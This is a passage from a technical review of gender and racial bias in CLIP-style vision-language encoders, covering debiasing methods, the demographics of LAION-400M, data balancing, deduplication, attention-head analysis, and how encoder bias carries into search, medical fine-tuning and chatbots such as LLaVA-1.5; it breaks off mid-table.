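*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no training and no labelled faces. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several versions that specify a man and several that specify a woman. CLIP's text network turns these into embeddings. The method then averages the embeddings for each gender and rescales each average to length one, which gives two reference points. The difference between them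 is a direction in the embedding space that represents gender.

Any embedding *e* can be split into a part along that direction, $e_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_\perp$. Earlier projection methods deleted one part completely, which can also remove useful meaning. Lian and colleagues shrink $e_\parallel$ instead. The new embedding is

$$u = \alpha\,\frac{e_\parallel}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\frac{e_\perp}{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}$$

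Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes gender entirely, and setting it to $\lVert e_\parallel\rVert$ leaves the embedding as it was. In between, less gender means a larger change to the embedding. The method measures both costs on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks the value at which they are equal:

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{E - \lVert e_\perp\rVert\sqrt{E^2-\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2}}{E^2+\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}, \qquad E = \lVert e_\parallel\rVert + \frac{1-\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}$$

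If $\lVert e_\parallel\rVert$ is 0.30, then $\lVert e_\perp\rVert$ is about 0.954, *E* is 0.454 and $\alpha^{*}$ is 0.116. The gender part shrinks from 0.30 to 0.116, and the new embedding still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the old one. For any gender part up to about 0.6, the formula keeps between 38% and 40% of it, so the output still leans towards one gender.

The team applied it to both images and text in OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They used captioned image datasets instead of FairFace so they could also check whether searches still found the right image. The table includes Orth-Proj, an older projection method that alters only the text.

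| | Original CLIP | Closed-form method | Orth-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, gender MaxSkew@1000 | 0.203 | 0.118 | 0.141 |
| COCO, MaxSkew@1000 for gender and skin tone | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.136 |
| CelebA, average gap in recall | 25.1 points | 23.6 points | 26.0 points |
| FACET, average gap in recall | 8.9 points | 8.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Flickr30K, right picture in top five | 91.0% | 90.4% | 84.4% |

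CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task here was to recognise blond hair equally well in four groups defined by gender and age. FACET tests occupations and activities, with groups defined by gender.

The closed-form method cut the gender skew of searches on Flickr30K by 42%, but reduced the recall gaps, which measure unequal performance, by only 6% to 7%. Orth-Proj also lowered the skew on Flickr30K, but slightly increased both gaps.

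The skew figures for COCO need careful reading because the test had only 1,368 picture-caption pairs. The top 1,000 left out just 368 of them, so MaxSkew could not have exceeded about 0.31. The "utility guarantee" in the paper's title limits only how far cosine similarities can move, so a classifier or search could still become less accurate.

### A lower score from the same encoder

Retrieval skew depends on the whole search system, so a skew score can fall even if nobody changes the encoder. Ali and colleagues searched for "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" separately, then returned half the results from each search. This simple method did very well on their measures of retrieval bias. It left the encoder's associations unchanged, so any other use of its embeddings would be unaffected.

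The extra vectors that Berg and colleagues trained are similarly limited. They change only the text embeddings, so they would not help a chatbot that uses CLIP's image network without its text network. Berg and colleagues also cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who showed in 2019 that supposedly gender-neutral word embeddings still contained gender bias in the distances between words, although debiasing had hidden it from one test.

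A debiasing method can also lower bias scores by discarding information, so a debiased model's bias score is of little use without an accuracy score. CLIP-clip deletes the embedding positions most closely related to gender. When Ali and colleagues kept 256 of ViT-B/16's 512 positions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.8% to 40.3%. Cutting many positions could also make the results of searches such as "a funny person" close to random. Fair PCA, which finds a projection that removes the linear relationship with gender, reduced disparities on most of their tests and left ImageNet accuracy at 63.8%.

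### When group membership should make no difference

Debiasing methods usually aim for independence, meaning that a person's group should not affect the result, but this is the wrong aim for some searches. Berg and colleagues give the example of "19th century dockworker", for which most of the correct pictures show men. Independence is also the wrong aim when a query names a group. When Lian and colleagues applied Orth-Proj to the image generator Stable Diffusion, the share of pictures showing the requested gender fell from 75.4% to 53.4%.

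Ali and colleagues propose three questions for deciding what a model should do. Does the task concern people? Would people from different backgrounds agree on the right label? And does the user want a decision about individuals or a varied set of examples? For tasks that don't concern people, such as telling cats from dogs, they ask only for accuracy. For the rest, the other two questions lead to four different conditions, each of which should have the same value for every group *z*:

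| | Decisions about individuals | A varied set of examples |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the label, e.g. "wearing glasses" | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z,\,Y=1)$ | $P(\hat{Y}=1,\,Z=z,\,Y=1)$ |
| People disagree, e.g. "a clever person" | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z)$ | $P(\hat{Y}=1,\,Z=z)$ |

The left-hand column contains the equal-recall and equal-rates conditions. In the right-hand column, equal numbers must come from each group, regardless of the group's size in the collection.

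Suppose a collection has 800 men and 200 women, and a search for "a clever person" returns 100 pictures. Equal rates require 80 men and 20 women, so everyone has a 10% chance of appearing. Equal numbers require 50 of each, which gives a woman a 25% chance and a man about 6%. A test on FairFace can't show which standard a debiasing method satisfies, because FairFace's groups are nearly equal in size.

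The question about agreement is the hardest to answer. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that one group of annotators may label pictures consistently in a way that other people would reject. They mention emotion recognition, which Microsoft withdrew from Azure, citing a lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are. If a developer treats "looks angry" as a label with a right answer, recall is measured against the annotators' judgments. An encoder could then satisfy the equal-recall condition perfectly while repeating a stereotype that all the annotators shared.

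## Where the bias comes from: training data, scale and parts of the network

An encoder can learn a bias from its training pictures and captions, and its size or design may strengthen or weaken that bias. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training pictures, so researchers look for the source of bias in models whose data they can inspect. Much of this work uses LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many OpenCLIP models.

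### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in the 375.7 million LAION-400M pictures that they could still download in September 2022. They did this in three steps:

1. A detection program drew about 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
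2. Three AI models labelled samples of these boxes, and the team generally kept only the examples on which all three agreed. To find enough people from each racial group, it searched the captions for related countries and terms.
3. The team used these examples to fine-tune two SigLIP classifiers, one for gender and one for race/ethnicity, and ran both on every box.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The race classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear". It labelled about 28% White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. White people therefore make up more than half of the boxes with a race label. Only 17% of the pictures show both men and women. In most of the others, every word of the caption appears alongside a single gender, which makes it easy for an encoder to link those words to that gender.

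The team then searched for captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of those pictures with its usual share:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ among pictures with crime words}}{\text{usual share of group } g} - 1$$

| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
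| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people therefore appear with crime words about three times as often as expected. The list of crime words includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "acquittal", so a caption can count without calling the person a criminal, for example if the picture shows a victim or a lawyer. The list also includes "battery", which usually has nothing to do with crime.

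Nothing in these captions obviously explains the high rate of crime-related labels that White faces received in OpenAI's 2021 test. This fits the idea that "White" is a weak label, but OpenAI may have used different captions.

The tone of the captions also varies between groups. Among captions that weren't neutral, a word-based program rated 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women as negative. For Middle Eastern people it was 40%, the highest of any racial group. The gender difference fits the association tests in which CLIP placed women closer to pleasant words. But although captions for women were less often negative, a program that detects hate speech gave them higher scores, and many of its highest scores were for sexual content.

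### Predicting an encoder's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether the gender imbalance around a word in LAION-400M predicts a model's bias for that word. They used 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each of which appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word *c*, they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated $f(c)$, the share that showed women. They compared this with $b(c)$, the word's single-concept effect size, which is positive for words closer to pictures of women.

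They then fitted a straight line:

$$\hat{b}(c) = \alpha + \beta f(c), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (b(c)-\hat{b}(c))^2}{\sum_c (b(c)-\bar{b})^2}$$

Here $\hat{b}(c)$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{b}$ is the average bias over all words. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the model's bias that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

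For an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ ranged from 57% to 71% depending on the probe images, and was highest when those images also came from LAION-400M. The team found similar trends in 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the words in So-B-IT, probably because many of them are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

The team also generated pictures for each word with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured the share that showed women. The line explained 64% of the variance for one version and 63% for the other. These generators were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so interpreting this result requires assuming that gender and words co-occur in much the same way there.

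Even with an $R^2$ of 64%, the line makes large errors for individual words, typically 60% of the standard deviation in bias between words. Some errors follow a pattern. Words that appear about equally often with men and women tend to lean male in CLIP, and many categories that appear mostly with women still produce mainly pictures of men in Stable Diffusion. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.

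The match between the data and the encoder was also poor within narrower groups of words. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned male in both. But the words that leaned most strongly in the data were only slightly more likely to lean strongly in the encoder. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not White.

### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

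The regression shows that the data and the encoder are biased in the same direction on many words. This agrees with Ghate and colleagues, who studied 131 models and concluded that pretraining data predict intrinsic bias. But neither study changed the data to see whether the bias would change with it.

Other features of the data could produce the same correlation. For example, captions that contain "nurse" may also contain "she", and the encoder could learn to associate "nurse" with women that way. If so, balancing the number of men and women who appear with "nurse" in the dataset would remove only part of the bias. Other web collections probably have similar imbalances, so an encoder trained on one of them might match the LAION-400M figures almost as well.

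The choice of words and labels can also strengthen the correlation. Words that name a gender, such as "actress", should have the same gender association in the data and the encoder even without a stereotype. The classifier that labelled the pictures sometimes relied on clothing, and if CLIP does the same, their results will match partly for that reason.

### Larger encoders and larger datasets

Another approach is to compare released models that differ in size or training data. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili and colleagues did this for six models, using FairFace and PATA, a collection of 4,934 pictures of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The table shows the max skew for crime-related labels. A value of 1 means one group received these labels twice as often as another. For race, the value is an average over all pairs of groups.

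| Encoder and training data | Gender skew, FairFace / PATA | Race skew, FairFace / PATA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 1.19 / 1.09 | 1.81 / 3.59 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.23 / 0.20 | 5.28 / 1.54 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION, 400 million | 0.45 / 1.86 | 1.64 / 0.69 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION, 400 million | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.76 / 2.18 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION, 2 billion | 1.07 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.34 |
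| ViT-L/14, LAION, 2 billion | 2.65 / 1.24 | 4.02 / 4.64 |

A larger encoder is not reliably more or less biased than a smaller one. Among models trained on OpenAI's data, the larger encoder had about four-fifths less gender skew on both FairFace and PATA, but its race skew was much higher on FairFace and lower on PATA. Among models trained on LAION data, the larger encoder had more race skew in all four comparisons and more gender skew in three of them.

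Increasing the LAION data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and race skew in three of four. The harm from more data was therefore not uniform, although the paper describes it that way. In the paper's table, LAION models have more gender skew than OpenAI models of the same size in three of four comparisons and less race skew in three of four. The abstract instead says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew.

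The researchers also tested two personality traits: communion, which covers warmth towards others, and agency, which covers competence and drive. The skews were smaller here, at most 0.84 for gender and 0.59 for race, but negative labels were much more common. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose a negative communion word for 62% of the FairFace portraits. Training the LAION ViT-B/32 on the larger dataset raised this share from 16% to 42% but reduced the gender skew from 0.50 to 0.34. The six models chose negative agency words for 2% to 36% of portraits.

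Some of these skews are based on small counts. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave a crime-related label to 3% of the PATA pictures, or about 150 people across five racial groups, so its race skew of 3.59 could change considerably if a few dozen labels were different.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of more training data depends on the size of the encoder. They tested 14 OpenCLIP models on portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using the same eight labels as in the earlier "human being" test. When trained on 2 billion LAION pairs instead of 400 million, the larger ViT-L models were 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way. For the smaller ViT-B models, these probabilities fell by 20% and 47%.

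The models in these comparisons differ in more than the number of training pairs. According to their names, the OpenCLIP checkpoints trained on the larger dataset processed 32 to 34 billion examples, counting repeats. Those trained on LAION-400M processed roughly 13 billion, in about 32 passes through the data. Longer training could account for some of the difference in results. The two sizes of encoder also split images into patches of different sizes.

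Comparisons with models trained on other datasets have the same problem. The *DataComp* model trained on pictures with blurred faces almost never chose a non-human label, but it classified 20.7% of the Black men in FairFace as women. Its data, filtering and training all differed from CLIP's, so these results cannot show what effect the blurring had.

### Balancing the data and training again

A stronger test is to train a new model, changing only the data. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this for language models by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions. In the largest such experiment on contrastive encoders, *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models on original and balanced versions of WebLI, Google's collection of web pictures.

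They distinguish two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias means that one gender appears more often overall. Association bias means that an occupation appears more often with one gender. Their method gives each example a probability *q* of staying in the dataset and chooses these probabilities so that, as nearly as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\tfrac{1}{2})\,]=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\tfrac{1}{2})\,y\,]=0$$

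where *s* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *y* is 1 if the example concerns a particular occupation. The first condition balances the genders overall, and the second balances them within the occupation.

Suppose a dataset contains 80 male pilots, 20 female pilots, 400 other men and 400 other women. Balancing it by keeping only 20 of the male pilots leaves 420 men and 420 women, with 20 pilots in each group. In WebLI, balancing removed about 10% of the examples.

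The team measured representation bias in the encoders by comparing the probabilities of the labels "man" and "woman" on random ImageNet pictures, which mostly show objects. Balancing the data reduced the preference for one gender. The order of training also mattered. Balanced data had a strong effect even when it was used only in the last 10% of training, so a short period of fine-tuning can correct this bias.

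Associations between gender and occupation also weakened, but the change was gradual and depended on the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A developer who fine-tunes an existing encoder can therefore expect less improvement on occupations.

The team also tried balancing proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", that might indirectly link gender to an occupation. For example, an encoder could still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, which appear with men elsewhere. Balancing the proxies reduced representation bias further but made the occupation results worse. The researchers suggest that the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

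Balancing did not significantly change how well the encoders recognised gender, so the bias did not fall simply because they lost that ability. Average accuracy at classifying objects improved, but image search got worse. The team traced both effects to the smaller number of people in the balanced data.

They then trained a SigLIP model on better-filtered data, with and without balancing. For each occupation, the model was given one random picture of a man and one of a woman and chose which person had that job. The table shows the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose men and how often it chose women. MIAP contains pictures of people in everyday scenes.

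| Largest gap for any occupation | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8 points | 38.2 points | 28.4 points |
| Balanced data | 29.9 points | 33.7 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, balancing reduced the model's preference for one gender from about 69% of the choices to 65%. Search and classification both improved slightly this time. The experiment is good evidence that imbalances in the data cause some of the encoder's bias, because the researchers changed the data themselves. But between 72% and 88% of each gap remained. Indirect associations and mistakes in the automatic labels used for balancing may explain part of the rest. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make systems built on the encoder fair.

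Google later used these techniques in a released encoder. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the original SigLIP L/16 associated pictures of random objects with "men" rather than "women" about 85.5% of the time, compared with about 57.3% for SigLIP 2 of the same size. An even split would be 50%. This is a large improvement in an encoder that many current systems use, but Google also changed the training tasks and the languages in the data, so balancing may not explain all of it. The comparison covers only random objects and doesn't show whether associations with occupations fell as much.

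### Removing duplicates without removing people

Developers also change their data to save money. Web collections contain many near-identical pictures, and the SemDeDup method can halve a dataset by removing them, with little loss of accuracy. It groups pictures by their CLIP embeddings, looks for near-duplicates within each group and keeps one picture from each set of near-duplicates.

*FairDeDup*, by Slyman, Lee and colleagues, changed the rule for which duplicate picture to keep. Their method finds which of 110 descriptions of people, combining traits such as age, gender and race, has the weakest match among the pictures kept so far. It then keeps the duplicate that best matches that description. They trained a ViT-B/16 on all of LAION-400M and on each half-sized version.

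| | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, average gender gap in recall | 10.4 points | 11.3 points | 10.9 points |
| FACET, largest gender gap in recall | 30.3 points | 34.6 points | 29.8 points |
| FairFace, gender MaxSkew@1000 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, race MaxSkew@1000 | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace, age MaxSkew@1000 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |
| ImageNet, right label in top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

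All three models made 16 passes through their data, so the two trained on half the data also had half as much training. Comparing SemDeDup with FairDeDup avoids this problem, because they differ only in which duplicates they keep. FairDeDup had less gender and race skew than SemDeDup but more age skew. Its gender skew was about the same as with the full data, so it mostly avoided the harm from SemDeDup.

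The change in who appears in the data may be small. Running the two methods on FACET's pictures lowered the share of people not labelled as masculine from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. FairDeDup also relies on CLIP to judge which pictures match each description, so it can inherit CLIP's mistakes about people.

### Four attention heads and the word "nurse"

Training data can explain why an encoder learns an association, but not which parts of the network carry it. In a Vision Transformer, each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. The final embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components, so researchers can alter one head's contribution and recalculate the result. An earlier paper, *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), also looked for bias in attention heads and tried to correct it.

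In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) examined an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs, whose vision encoder has 384 attention heads. Using 25,416 FACET pictures of people in 42 occupations, they looked for heads whose output matched gender words such as "woman" or "he" more specifically than other demographic words. They found four, all in the last three layers.

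The unaltered encoder labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors "nurse". It labelled only 13.4% of the women and 37.2% of the men "doctor". The team then replaced the contribution of each of the four heads with its average over all the pictures, so each head added the same thing to every picture's embedding.

To measure the effect, the team used Cramér's V, which for two genders is

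$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of pictures and $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for men and women depart from those expected if gender made no difference. *V* is 0 when the predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 when the relationship is as strong as possible.

| | Overall *V* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered encoder | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Four selected heads averaged | 0.362 | 64.72% |
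| Four random heads averaged, mean of 10 trials | 0.381 | 64.16% |

Altering any four heads might weaken the encoder and reduce the differences it shows between groups, so the team repeated the procedure with random heads from the same layers as a control (last row). *V* did not change on average and varied by only about 0.002 between trials. The selected heads therefore seem to carry information about gender that affects the predictions.

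The overall effect is small, a reduction of 5%, and it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.362 is bias. The overall figure cannot be a simple average over the occupations with significant gender differences, because only two occupations had a *V* above 0.381 and the third highest was 0.298. If it comes from pooling all the predictions, part of it reflects the different jobs that men and women have in FACET, so even a perfect classifier would not score zero.

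The effect on doctors was much larger. The share of female doctors labelled "nurse" fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, while the share of male doctors labelled "nurse" fell from 39.4% to 36.7%. The share of female doctors correctly labelled rose to 29.6%. A single head in the final layer produced most of this change. But accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the encoder had also been using gender to recognise them. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the procedure as a way to find bias rather than remove it.

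The same approach hardly worked for age. Averaging three selected heads lowered *V* only from 0.224 to 0.222. Age bias may be spread more widely through the network, or the method may be bad at finding it.

The gender result may also be too favourable. The team chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by trying 2,400 combinations on the same pictures used in the final test and keeping the one that gave the lowest *V* without reducing accuracy. The random control does not correct for this, because it averages ten sets of heads instead of picking the best of many. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 0.019, which is large compared with the variation between random sets, but a test on new pictures might find a smaller drop.

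## Whether the bias reaches systems built on CLIP

How much of CLIP's bias reaches users depends on which of its two networks a system keeps and how the system uses the output. A photo search keeps both networks and ranks pictures by their similarity to the query. A chatbot that accepts pictures usually keeps only the image network and passes its output to a language model. Stable Diffusion and similar image generators keep only the text network and use its embedding of the prompt to guide image generation. Bias could reach users through any of these three kinds of system, but finding it in one does not show that it is present in the others.

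### Searching with the similarity scores

A search built on CLIP only sorts results by CLIP's scores, so any skew in those scores reaches the user. It is less clear whether a short association test can predict what a search will return.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested this on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and on BLIP-2. The study is separate from the comparison of 131 encoders, though some of the researchers are the same. Its main experiment had four steps:

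1. The team made 1,000 face pictures for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) by blending pairs of portraits from the Chicago Face Database within each group.
2. For each picture, they calculated an association effect size. It measures how much closer the picture lies to the 25 most pleasant words than to the 25 most unpleasant ones, in a list of 20,000 words that people had rated.
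3. The model retrieved the 500 best matches for the picture from the whole list, with each word in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy". The team averaged the ratings of those 500 words.
4. Within each group, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the effect sizes and the average ratings.

They also ran the search from text to pictures, and measured which groups a pleasant or unpleasant query returned.

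| The search starts from | It returns | Measured in the results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Rated words | Pleasantness | 0.81 |
| Phrases naming a group | Rated pictures | Pleasantness | 0.78 |
| Rated pictures | Phrases naming a group | Each group's share | 0.91 |
| Rated words | Faces | Each group's share | 0.78 |

The study's 114 correlations average 0.83. They include 42 baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but leaving these out hardly changes the average.

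High correlations are unsurprising here because the effect sizes and the rankings come from the same cosine similarities. They are still useful, because they mean that a test with 50 words predicts fairly well what a search through 20,000 items will return.

Each correlation is calculated within one group, so it does not show whether one group fares worse than another. A correlation of 0.8 for Black women means that the pictures of Black women with the most negative effect sizes also tend to retrieve the most negative words. If every rating in that group fell by the same amount, its pictures would be retrieving less pleasant words, but the correlation would not change.

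The same caution applies to differences between groups. In image searches using phrases that named a group, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the models learned less about Black and Asian men because texts mention them less often. In one of the baseline checks, however, the correlation was higher for Black women (0.86) than for White women (0.53), which they attribute to the habit of writing just "women" when the women are White. Both explanations are plausible, but the team offered them after seeing the results. A low correlation also means that the association test predicts the search results poorly for that group, but those results may be just as biased.

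The researchers warn that larger models pass on more bias. For pictures of White women, the correlation was 0.78 with ViT-B/32 and 0.88 with ViT-L/14, but two sizes of CLIP are too few to establish a trend. The larger model also did better on the baseline check of pleasant pictures and words, so it may simply represent pleasantness more consistently.

### Fine-tuning CLIP to diagnose glaucoma

Developers often fine-tune CLIP before using its scores, which gives them a chance to reduce bias. FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues presented in 2024, is a method for doing this in medicine. It trains CLIP on eye scans paired with summaries of doctors' notes, and adds a penalty when the scores of one group of patients differ from everyone's:

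$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{g} d(S_{\text{all}}, S_g)$$

Here $S_{\text{all}}$ is the distribution of similarities between each scan and its own note, $S_g$ is the same distribution for group *g*, and *d* is the Sinkhorn distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments. The fine-tuned models compared each scan with "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". For ViT-B/16, the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen scan with glaucoma scores higher for the disease than one without it. Random guessing gives 50%. The team trained a separate FairCLIP model for each attribute and ran everything three times; the ± figures are standard deviations across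 runs.

| AUC for | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 67.2% ± 1.2 | 63.2% ± 1.6 |
| Men | 74.1% ± 2.2 | 69.0% ± 2.5 |
| Asian patients | 73.4% ± 3.0 | 72.4% ± 1.7 |
| Black patients | 71.5% ± 1.8 | 68.4% ± 2.6 |
| White patients | 68.7% ± 2.2 | 64.5% ± 1.7 |
| Non-Hispanic patients | 70.5% ± 1.7 | 65.7% ± 4.2 |
| Hispanic patients | 59.8% ± 1.6 | 55.9% ± 3.0 |
| English speakers | 70.3% ± 1.7 | 64.4% ± 1.7 |
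| Spanish speakers | 62.8% ± 1.9 | 50.9% ± 1.1 |

FairCLIP scored lower on average than ordinary fine-tuning for every group. The gap between men and women narrowed by about a point, but only because accuracy fell more for men. For Spanish speakers, FairCLIP did little better than guessing.

Small groups make some of these results unstable. Because 97.3% of the patients preferred English, a test set of 2,000 with the same mix would include only about 54 people who preferred another language. A variant of FairCLIP that trained on race and gender together scored 73.7% for Spanish speakers, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Other fairness measures improved in some cases and worsened in others, often by less than the variation between runs.

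In the model trained on race, the penalty cut the Sinkhorn distance for Asian patients from about 4,800 to 29, but the AUC gap between Asian and White patients widened from 4.7 to 7.9 points. One reason may be that making scans match their own notes equally well across groups need not make diagnosis equally accurate, because the diagnosis depends on which of two labels a scan matches better.

Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code did not follow the published formula and selected the best model using the test data. Their corrected version did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning for gender and language but much worse for race. They conclude that FairCLIP improved neither fairness nor performance. The unequal results for glaucoma are a different problem from stereotypes in captions, because some groups' cases may be harder to diagnose from a scan.

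### An image encoder inside a chatbot

A chatbot's language model cannot use CLIP's image embeddings directly, because it expects vectors like the ones that represent words. Developers therefore train a connector between the two. In the design that Ramos and colleagues used, the connector has two layers:

$$h = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 v)$$

where *v* is a vector from the image encoder, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of numbers learned in training, and GELU is a simple function that lets the connector do more than rotate and stretch its input. The language model receives *h* alongside the words of the user's question and writes an answer.

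The team picked ten of the 29 CLIP models they had compared on parts of PHASE, with similar general accuracy (between 60% and 65%) but different levels of bias. The team connected each model to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and trained only the connector, using the same data and settings every time. Then they checked whether the most biased encoders produced the most biased chatbots.

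The team scored each encoder for unequal caption matching and for retrieval skew. They then had the chatbots answer questions about pictures and write captions. For each task, they measured how far accuracy or caption quality differed between groups and whether the output exaggerated links with a group. For captions, for example, they trained a classifier to guess a person's gender or skin tone from the text alone, and compared how well it did on the chatbot's captions and on human ones.

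Combining the measures and attributes gave 28 correlations, most of them weak and none statistically significant. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the chatbot, which are different attributes. Encoders that did better on pictures of men did not reliably lead to chatbots that did the same.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and an experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 30% of the time. Using all 29 models would have raised that to about 80%, but the models would have differed more in general accuracy.

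Noise in the bias scores weakens the correlations further. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, then on average

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If both scores had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. The same team had found that an encoder's bias on one kind of picture is a poor predictor of its bias on another, so low reliability is a real possibility. Still, the 28 results count against a strong and consistent link between these scores.

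### Did the ten encoders become the same?

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because training removed the differences between encoders. The language model was frozen, so every connector had to translate its encoder's output into the same space.

To test this, they listed the cosine similarity of every pair of PHASE pictures for each model. They then compared the lists from each pair of models, again using cosine similarity, which averaged 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 for the output of the trained connectors. They conclude that bias in the encoder is "largely irrelevant to downstream bias".

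The rise to 0.994 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little, even if the lists are unrelated. Suppose the pairs of pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Two unrelated lists of this kind would score

$$\frac{0.80^2}{0.80^2+0.06^2} \approx 0.994$$

The increase could therefore be partly due to the connectors pushing all pictures closer together. A correlation between the lists, which ignores their averages, would show whether the models also came to place the same pictures close together.

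Even if the embeddings did converge, they could have converged on a shared bias, which a correlation across models would miss because it detects only the effects of things that differ between models. Suppose all ten encoders place female doctors equally close to nurses, and all ten chatbots call female doctors "nurses" as a result. There would be no correlation, even though the encoders caused every error. A shared bias is likely because the ten models come from one suite and already resembled one another before any connector was trained.

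The experiment suggests that choosing the CLIP model with the lowest bias score is not a dependable way to get a fairer chatbot. It does not show what happens when developers train the image encoder further, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL. An earlier study by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, which the team cites, found that bias from pretraining could carry over into vision models, but only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased.

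### Changing the encoder's output in LLaVA-1.5

A more direct test is to alter the image encoder inside a finished chatbot and see whether its answers change. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5, leaving the language model unchanged. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder is the higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

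They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among these features, which they call neurons, they looked for ones that were active for at least 90% of the pictures of one group but not for that many pictures of any other. They chose the most active neuron for each gender, set it to zero and converted the features back into an embedding $\hat{v}$. The system then used a mixture of the new embedding and the original *v*:

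$$v' = \alpha\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)v$$

The table shows the effect of different values of $\alpha$. It also includes results for the same procedure applied to the image network of CLIP ViT-B/16, used for search. LLaVA's bias score is the share of questions about traits, skills and occupations to which it answered "yes" at significantly different rates for pictures of men and women.

| $\alpha$ | CLIP, gender MaxSkew@1000 | CLIP, accuracy on ten easy classes | LLaVA-1.5, gender-bias score | LLaVA-1.5, general ability (MME score) |
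|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 99.5% | 0.62 | 1,440 |
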